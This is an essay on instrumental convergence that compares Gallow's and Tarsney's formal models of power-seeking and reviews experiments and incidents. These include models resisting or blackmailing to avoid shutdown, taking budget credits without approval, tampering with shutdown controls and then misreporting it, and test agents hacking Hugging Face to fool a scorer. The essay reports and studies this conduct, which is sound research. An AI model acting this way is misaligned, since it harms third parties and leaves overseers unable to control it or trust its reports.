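Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or developing technology generally leaves less to chance. If Sia improves her own mind, she might leave more to chance, because she cannot know what she will choose once she is cleverer. Even staying alive might leave more to chance if she is a new and disruptive kind of agent, since the world would go on much as before after her death.

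A commenter on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, asked whether Sia would at least tend to eliminate other agents, since the world would be more predictable without them. Gallow replied that even if a future without people were predictable, the plan of eliminating them might not be, because people would respond to an attack and Sia might find their response very hard to foresee. He also stressed that an agent can be more likely to choose one option than another without being likely to choose it. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone picks either.

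A further problem with relying on this measure, in either direction, is that an option's score depends on how finely we distinguish worlds. Suppose an option leads to one certain world, and we then distinguish worlds by how a coin lands on a distant table. The option now leads to two equally likely worlds, and its score drops from 1 to 0.71, although nothing about the option has changed. If we divide the results of every option in the same way, the options keep the same order. But we can describe the results of some options in more detail than others, and the theorem does not specify how much detail to include.

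### Plans and later choices

Someone in the same discussion objected that one-off decisions are irrelevant, because convergent goals are supposed to put an agent in a better position *later*. Gallow answered that he had started with the easy cases and then extended the results to sequences of decisions. How the results extend depends on how Sia plans.

He illustrates this with a game in which Sia wants only paperclips. She can first give us 90 paperclips or nothing, and later give us one paperclip or nothing. Yesterday we infallibly predicted whether she would give us the single paperclip, and if we predicted that she would, we gave her 100. If she gives us the 90, we keep the prediction secret. Otherwise, we tell her what it was before she decides about the single paperclip.

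Her best plan is to keep the 90 and later hand over the one, which leaves her with 99. A *resolute* agent chooses the best plan and sticks to it. A *sophisticated* agent first works out what she will do later, and plans around that. A sophisticated Sia foresees that once she knows the prediction, she will see no point in handing over the paperclip, and so will end up with nothing. She therefore pays 90 to remain ignorant, later hands over one more, and finishes with nine. (This assumes that she always does what she would be most pleased to learn she had done.)

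A resolute Sia in effect makes one choice among whole plans, and she is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. But some first steps belong to more plans than others. Suppose Sia sees ten prizes on ten successive days. Each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait, though she has to take the tenth prize if she gets that far. There are ten plans, each with a 10 per cent chance of being the best, and nine of them begin with waiting. So she waits on the first day with a probability of 90 per cent. A sophisticated Sia compares the first prize with the best of the other nine, so she also waits with a probability of 90 per cent. Gallow concludes that Sia tends to make choices that allow her more choices later.

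The same mechanism also favours Sia keeping her desires. Suppose she will choose between *a* and *b*, but can first adopt new desires that would make her choose *a*. If she cares only about which one she gets, there is a one-half chance that she prefers *b* and so wants to keep her desires. Otherwise, she doesn't mind whether they change. If she also cares about whether her desires change, there are three possible outcomes: she keeps them and gets *a*, keeps them and gets *b*, or changes them and gets *a*. When the values she assigns to these outcomes come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so there is a two-thirds chance that she will keep her desires. This is a claim about what she is likely to do, so it doesn't conflict with the argument in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, which concerns what rationality requires.

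Gallow says this holds for many decisions but not all. For example, suppose Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing it will make her want only to press the right one. She can then keep her original desire only by never pressing the left button.

### Why not survival?

A commenter suggested to Gallow that having more choices later seems to require staying alive, and that resources seem to provide more choices. Gallow agreed that in some decisions a tendency towards more choices would also be a tendency towards survival or resources, but he thinks that in others it would not. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again.

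Suppose that there are at most ten rounds and that, as Gallow assumes, a resolute Sia is equally likely to follow any plan. She has 11 possible plans, one for each number of rounds from zero to ten, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. Her chance of playing at least one round is therefore 91 per cent. Averaged over all the plans, her chance of surviving the game is about 47 per cent.

The example proves that a tendency to have more choices is different from a tendency to survive. But it gets this result by ending the game as soon as Sia takes the safe option, when she is still alive and would normally have more decisions to make. If we let her make a few dozen ordinary choices after taking the safe option, most of the plans would begin with it. So the example doesn't show that the two tendencies usually lead to different choices.

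The link between eliminating people and having more choices is weaker. People might threaten Sia's survival, and with it her later choices. But Gallow points out that other agents also force decisions on us, so an agent alone in the universe might have less to decide.

### Should similar worlds have similar values?

The commenter who thought one-off decisions irrelevant had proposed the world of 1,000 numbers, where improving technology first makes every later change larger. Gallow replied by repeating that a resolute Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. The commenter agreed, but said that this was the wrong question. Sia is as likely to prefer a plan of a million small changes as a plan that improves technology first and then makes 999,999 large changes. Even so, almost all the *best* plans, across her possible desires, could still begin with improving technology.

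That is correct, and Gallow's example of the ten prizes shows why. In any pair of the ten plans, each is equally likely to be the better one, yet we can predict Sia's first step with 90 per cent confidence. Gallow might have done better to apply his test to first steps, as the commenter suggested, and to call a step convergent if Sia is more likely to take it than by chance.

Gallow replied that two tendencies compete in such a case. If an early step opens up more choices, more plans include it, but each of those plans may leave more to chance. He had no idea which tendency would be stronger in the commenter's world. Suppose Sia can stop now, which leads to one certain world, or continue and then choose between two plans. If each plan has a certain outcome, she continues with a probability of 67 per cent. If each plan instead leaves four equally likely worlds open, the probability falls to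 60 per cent. It can never fall below 50 per cent here, because stopping is a single plan and no single plan has more than an even chance of being the best. When there are many plans on both sides, as in the commenter's world, uncertainty could push the probability of taking the early step below 50 per cent.

The commenter then changed the example so that neither tendency would apply. In the revised example, everything is certain, and an agent has the same number of possible acts whether or not it has improved its technology. Under Gallow's conditions, improving technology would now have no advantage, because each first step leads to equally many plans, each plan leads to a different world, and the value of each world is drawn independently. The commenter still expected almost all agents to improve their technology.

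They disagree here because of the independence condition. The commenter draws Sia's desires from a kind of random function that can give similar worlds similar values. If Sia likes a world in which one of the numbers reaches 100, she will probably also like worlds in which it reaches 99 or 101, so being able to get to that region quickly is useful to her. If the values of neighbouring worlds are independent, there are no regions worth getting to.

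Several others in the discussion objected to independence for this reason, and one wrote that agents would violate it very strongly in practice. This seems right. If Sia calculates a trillion digits of pi in two worlds that differ only in the position of one pebble, independence requires that learning how much she likes one world gives us no information about how much she likes the other. An agent with desires like that is possible, but it would hardly have means and ends, because it would have a separate attitude to each complete history.

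Gallow replied that he had chosen the most natural probability distribution he could think of, and had tried to be charitable to Bostrom by following the orthogonality thesis. He asked to hear of a better distribution if there is one. It is reasonable to ask this of people who say that "most" goals favour seeking power. But the orthogonality thesis doesn't support independence, because it leaves open whether an agent that wants one thing will also want something almost identical.

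His central result holds without independence. Even if similar worlds have similar values, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two plans, as long as reversing all her desires gives a set that is just as likely as the original. But without independence we lose the guaranteed minimum chance for each option, the general advantage of options that leave less to chance, and, most importantly for Bostrom's list, the reason for thinking that improving technology is no more likely than any other first step.

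### Which position is more powerful?

Tarsney also studies an agent with random goals, but he does not assume independence. His agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function gives each of at least three outcomes a number from 0 to 1. Swapping these numbers among the outcomes does not change how likely the assignment is. Every range of utility functions has some chance of occurring, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

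Tarsney describes an agent's position by its available *lotteries*, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. An agent with more power has a larger set of lotteries. He then asks how likely an agent with randomly drawn goals is to choose the more powerful of two positions: at least as likely as to choose the other, strictly more likely, or almost certain. He requires the answer to hold for every way of drawing goals that meets his conditions.

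If one position offers every lottery that a second does and some more, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the first. The agent isn't certain to choose it, because it may prefer none of the extra lotteries to the shared ones. It is almost certain to choose the first position only if that position extends the second's lotteries in every direction.

This gives some support to several items on Bostrom's list. Survival never takes a lottery away from an agent, because a living agent could presumably do nothing and get the same lottery as a dead one. Free information never takes one away either, because the agent could ignore what it learned. Tarsney thinks all-purpose resources such as money and energy might extend an agent's lotteries in every direction, though he grants that this takes more idealisation. Money, for example, would have to help with *any* end.

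Real choices rarely extend an agent's lotteries in every direction, so Tarsney also tries to compare positions by how much they let an agent do, regardless of which outcomes are involved. One position is at least as powerful as a second if we can relabel the outcomes so that the first offers everything the second does. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the first position, but offering strictly more lotteries no longer guarantees that the agent is strictly more likely to choose it.

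His example has three outcomes. If the agent goes up, it gets them with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). If it goes down, it can choose between two lotteries, with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery for going up into the first of these, so going down gives the agent more power. But the agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second, and these preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery only makes going down more attractive to agents that would have gone down anyway. Tarsney restores a strict tendency by requiring the relabelled lotteries to fit inside the larger set with some room to spare in every direction.

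We might try to do better by scoring each position's power. For example, we could find the highest probability the agent could give each event and average the results. Tarsney proves that no such complete ranking works for every random agent. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest, giving that outcome a probability of 3/12 and the others 1/12 each.

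An agent that is easy to please might give one terrible outcome a utility of 0 and every other outcome a utility of 1. Its expected utility is 1 if it can rule out the terrible outcome, but only 11/12 if it can instead make one of the other outcomes more likely. An agent that is hard to please might give its favourite outcome a utility of 1 and every other outcome a utility of 0. Its expected utility is only 1/9 if it can rule out an outcome, but 3/12 if it can instead make its favourite more likely. We therefore need to know something about the kind of goals an agent is likely to have before we can say which position is more powerful, in a sense that would predict its choice.

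Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is easier to rank, because no position is better for any of Tarsney's agents. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good, because an agent's expected utility changes gradually as its lotteries do. If we score the agent's favourite outcome as 1 and its least favourite as 0, the ability to bring about any outcome with 99 per cent probability has an expected utility of at least 0.99, whatever the agent wants. Few other positions could be as good, whether the agent is hard or easy to please.

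Such an agent would not necessarily take power away from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, but are so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each of them then has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and refuse to defer to each other, one of them can be sure of getting its way only if the others cannot stop it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power involves disempowering others.

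### Where the models disagree

Gallow and Tarsney both model agents that have random desires and maximise expected utility. Tarsney finds some support for convergence on survival and resources, while Gallow finds no general tendency towards either. The difference comes mostly from whether an outcome's description includes how the agent reached it.

Suppose that a garden will stay bare if Sia dies, but that if she lives, she can leave it bare or plant trees. In Tarsney's model, she might care only about the garden, in which case she never has a reason to prefer dying. Half the time she prefers trees, so she chooses to live. Otherwise she prefers a bare garden and is indifferent between dying and living without planting. Tarsney's agents settle such ties at random, so overall she lives with a probability of 75 per cent. In Gallow's model, the world where she dies and the garden stays bare is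 different from the one where she lives and leaves it bare. Each of the three possible worlds is equally likely to be her favourite, so she lives with a probability of 67 per cent. In the remaining third of cases, she prefers to die.

Both models therefore predict survival here, and Gallow's refusal to list survival as convergent is less of a disagreement than it sounds. He denies that Sia would generally tend to choose survival across all the decisions she might face. Tarsney's argument also assumes that living idly leads to the same lottery as dying. This assumption could fail, because people might behave very differently if an idle superintelligence were still running.

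Gallow's model sometimes predicts a *stronger* tendency towards having more choices than Tarsney's does. In Tarsney's example with three outcomes, the agent is equally likely to go up or down. If we analyse the same choice as Gallow would, with normally distributed values, there are three plans with independent values, and two of them go down, so the agent goes down with a probability of about 67 per cent. Gallow's Sia may like an outcome better just because she reached it by going down, so every extra path gives her another chance of finding something she likes.

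Tarsney accepts that an agent might care about its own acts as well as their results, and that if some agents were averse enough to seeking power, no goal would be certain to attract every random agent. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's desires, we should think it no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it, so random agents might still be more likely than not to choose more powerful positions. This is plausible, but the tendency would weaken as agents cared more about their acts. If Sia's feelings about taking over were strong enough to outweigh all the effects of doing so, she would be about equally likely to take over or do nothing.

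Gallow and Tarsney also differ over how much a weak tendency matters. Gallow emphasises that even if Sia is somewhat likelier to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, that does not make extermination likely. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. These remarks are compatible, but Gallow is discussing one option among very many, with perhaps a small chance of being chosen, while Tarsney is discussing an even chance. Which remark applies depends on how many of an agent's plans involve seeking power and how the agent values them.

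Neither Gallow nor Tarsney argues that real AI systems will have random desires. Tarsney says he has given no reason to think so, and that future agents might predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power. One commenter on Gallow's draft argued that the only non-arbitrary way to assign probabilities to goals is to use the goals that actual training tends to produce. Gallow ends the paper by calling for empirical work on whether future systems will have desires and, if so, which ones they are likely to have.

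## Do actual AI systems pursue what would help them?

Researchers can already gather some evidence on Gallow's question about what future systems will want. Developers now give language models tools and let them work on computers for hours or days, so researchers can observe what the models do when a harmful or forbidden step would help them finish a task.

### Are these systems goal-directed?

The first premise in the inference from usefulness to pursuit was that the agent does whatever it judges will best serve its final goals. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) has challenged this picture of AI systems as maximisers. Thorstad cites the challenge without pursuing it, and does the same in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026).

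Calling a system a maximiser can also be uninformative, because whatever it does, we can invent a utility function that it maximises by giving a value of 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else. The inference works only if the system chooses acts for what they will bring about, so that it would choose differently if a different act worked better.

Suppose two programming assistants would write the same program on an ordinary day. One picks whatever makes it most likely that the program gets written, so it has some reason to seize a data centre. The other has simply learned to do the things that produce good code. It might understand the argument for seizing the data centre, and even find it logically sound, without being motivated to act on it. The inference from usefulness to pursuit holds only for the first assistant, though real systems may be a mixture of the two, as people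 are.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a related criticism in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He thinks that people who predict inevitable disaster from power-seeking mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. In particular, they assume that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas Anthropic's researchers have found them to be much more psychologically complex. He still considers power-seeking a real risk, but on more moderate grounds.

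*On the adolescence of technology* replies that the single goal is "a carefully argued conclusion", not a hidden assumption. Suppose an agent values several things, and the value of each levels off at a different rate as the agent gets more of it. The agent will then spend nearly everything on whichever levels off most slowly, and so behave much as if it had only one goal.

This reply is right about how the agent would divide its resources. Suppose it has 1,000 units to divide between two goals. Spending *x* units on the first is worth 1 − e^(−*x*), and spending *y* units on the second is worth 1 − 1/(1 + *y*). The agent does best by spending about 14 units on the first goal and 986 on the second, but those 14 units achieve the first goal almost completely. If that goal were for people to have what they need, they would have nearly all of it. The reply is more worrying if none of the agent's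 goals protects people, or if protecting them takes a large share of the resources.

Other critics of Amodei say that a system that never seeks power will not be powerful enough for ambitious work, and that somebody could always build a stronger one that does. They may be right, but their argument is partly a prediction about what people will build, and it gives no reason to expect the second programming assistant to seize a data centre.

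### What would count as evidence?

We can test the inference without knowing a system's final goals if somebody has assigned it a task. We need a means that would help with the task, a system that can recognize that the means would help, and a record of whether the system uses it. We also need to compare cases where the means would help with cases where it would not. If a system copies itself to a second computer equally often in both, usefulness does not explain the copying.

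The assigned task may make a large difference. *SchemeArena* (2026) measured how often four models schemed, which roughly means covertly pursuing aims their users would not want. Giving the models an explicit long-term goal raised the rate to between 74 and 81 per cent, and putting them under pressure as well added little.

### Resisting shutdown

A well-known experiment on Anthropic's Claude 4 shows why a comparison matters. As Thorstad describes it, the model could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The model found a means of staying on, but the story provided both the prospect of shutdown and a way to avert it, so the model may have been playing the part that the story seemed to call for. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko,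 2026) raises this worry about role-play tests in general.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues used a plainer task in what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive study of shutdown resistance so far. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and a command for requesting the next one. Partway through, they told each model that its next request would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

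The researchers had told the models to solve the problems, and shutdown would interrupt that, so what sounds like self-preservation may have been an attempt to finish the task. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2 per cent.

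Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether unclear instructions explained the remaining resistance to shutdown. According to Thorstad, three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions explained that the way to shut down was to keep requesting problems. They also stopped when the instructions said they were being shut down because a more capable system was going to replace them.

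The result about replacement is hard to explain by a desire to survive, since a system with that desire would have had more reason to resist once it knew it would be wiped out. But the resistance could still have been instrumental. A model that wanted to do what its user asked might have stayed on because that seemed useful for finishing the problems, then shut down once it understood that the user preferred this. So ambiguity in the instructions is a good alternative to the claim that these models value survival as a means to almost any goal, but it is compatible with means-ends reasoning.

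### A useful shortcut and a useless one

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed a test that separates usefulness from permission. They gave ten models seven computer tasks that a remote office assistant might do. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the model had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. The model could scale the service down and ask for an extension, or it could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the model had to submit an analysis before its computer was switched off, and the shortcut was to interfere with the shutdown controls.

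Each task came in eight versions, and each model attempted each version three times, for 1,680 runs in all. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues mostly used automatic checks of what had changed on the computer, so the results did not depend on the models' own reports of what they had done. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The rates in five of the versions, each with 210 runs, were as follows.

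| Is the shortcut allowed? | Would it help with the task? | Is the official route open? | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 4 (1.9%) |
| The policy is vague | Yes | Yes | 14 (6.7%) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 17 (8.1%) |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 (0.5%) |
| No | Yes | No | 37 (17.6%) |

The two versions that allowed the shortcut are the most relevant to Bostrom's inference, because they differ only in whether the shortcut would help. Models took it 17 times when it was useful and once when it was not. This is fairly good evidence that usefulness affects what these systems do, although a few models and tasks account for most of the cases, so the runs are hardly independent.

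Usefulness was still far from enough to make models take the shortcut, which they left unused in 193 of 210 runs even when they had permission. But they had little need of it, since they completed nearly 99 per cent of the tasks whenever the official route was open. For the same reason, the low rate at which they took a forbidden shortcut is weak evidence that they avoided it because it was forbidden. A system that aimed only to finish the task could also have taken the official route.

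Blocking the official route is a harder test, because the agent then can't complete the task without taking the shortcut. Doing so raised the rate from 1.9 to 17.6 per cent, while telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In the budget task, one model, GLM-5.1, took 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

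A system that cared only about finishing would have taken the shortcut every time it could. The models did not take it in 173 of the 210 blocked runs, so either many of them cared about something else, such as following the rules, or they failed to find the shortcut or carry it out. A small follow-up with the two Gemini models suggests that the rules matter to some extent. On the three tasks where the shortcut was most common, they took it in 13 of 18 blocked runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to four, and so did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

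The models also differed greatly. The two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. A perfect record over 168 runs doesn't rule out rare shortcuts, since a model that took one in every hundred runs on average would still have about an 18 per cent chance of taking none in that many independent runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their results do not by themselves confirm the instrumental convergence thesis, because the study recorded the models' behaviour, not their goals. Some of the shortcuts, such as overriding maintenance controls to continue a deployment, are also not clearly on Bostrom's list.

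### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

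In a test of hacking skill, OpenAI had given each agent the task of breaking into a particular program using a particular flaw. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. They believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they wanted to learn enough about it to fool it.

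METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The early reports had given a simpler motive. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the models were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, METR found that 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in gaining credentials or infrastructure more broadly. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. These figures are rough because METR had other AI agents classify the motives and had no time to check the results in detail.

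The case fits the inference well in some respects. The agents had a task, little chance of completing it honestly, and a means they thought might help. They also knew the attack went beyond what they had been asked to do. One agent acknowledged this but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. A third objected that emailing a researcher for access would be manipulative, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. But METR found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

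The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up the check they were trying to get around, and they could have passed by submitting answers they already had. They also gained little from the attack that would have helped them fool a scorer. So they pursued something because they *believed* it would help, and greater skill at pursuing means did not stop them from misjudging which means they needed. METR adds that they often had no clear idea how the attack would serve their purpose and hoped to find something interesting. Seeking access because it might be useful is close to what Bostrom predicts for resources, but it could also be a habit from training that rewarded wide exploration.

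Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so the agents were not single-minded either. Amodei's point about complexity therefore seems to apply to them. But their complexity did not make them harmless, because their wish to help each other was one of the reasons they joined in.

That wish also suggests a rival explanation. Of the 100 agents, 25 were acting at least partly on another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and METR reports that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that joined because it treated a message as an instruction would be doing what it was told, perhaps without considering whether the attack would help with its own task.

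OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This description is fair, because OpenAI had told the agents to use only the intended flaw and most of them were trying to get a passing score by any route. The attack was a plausible way to get a passing score but not a way to do the task as OpenAI had set it, so the case supports the inference only if the agents were pursuing the score or something close to it.

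### What a model says and what it does

Thorstad offers an exchange with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as evidence of moral understanding. He asked it to imagine being the superintelligent system in Russell's example, with curing cancer as its only aim, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It replied that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering without causing unnecessary harm.

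GPT-4o's answer is evidence that the model can recognise a terrible means and explain what is wrong with it, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do with a laboratory, a deadline and no honest way of succeeding. GPT-4o had no cure to give up by refusing. Thorstad also named the harmful means himself and asked about it directly, whereas an agent carrying out a task usually has to notice for itself that a promising step is wrong.

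Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could also state what was wrong with their plan, but they went ahead anyway. In *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini Flash described a credit transfer as approved by the finance department when it was not. Gemini Pro modified the shutdown controls, then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such mismatches do not establish deliberate deception. But the mismatches are a good reason to check the state of the computer before believing a model's report that it showed restraint.

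A model that gives a good answer may still behave well. GPT-5.5 left its budget task unfinished when it could have taken the credits, and this kind of evidence would support Thorstad's optimism better than the conversation does.

### From these systems to a wide range of agents

As evidence for a claim about many different agents, the attack by 700 agents is closer to two observations than to 700. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of them were copies of one model and that the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The copies also read each other's messages. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

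We also cannot infer that 58 per cent of such agents will attack a company if they get the chance, because the 1,200 agents were only those that joined the message board, often after finding that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the attackers were 3.5 per cent of them. We do not know how many of the others would have joined if they had found the board.

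Thorstad considers the argument that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, so some future systems probably will too, and they will do so even when their acts would lead to an existential catastrophe. He expects critics to accept the first two claims but thinks the evidence gives little support to the third, partly because the systems in Schlatter's experiment did no significant harm. That reason looks weaker after the attack on Hugging Face, which affected a real company, but breaking into a company is far less harmful than disempowering humanity. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour.

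Good behaviour is no easier to generalise from. *Instrumental Choices* tested ten language models on short tasks, and developers probably trained most of these models to follow instructions. If this training is why they usually left the shortcuts alone, a system trained differently might take them much more often. An untrustworthy system might also leave small shortcuts alone because it had little to gain from them, and these tasks offered nothing as valuable as control over its own future.
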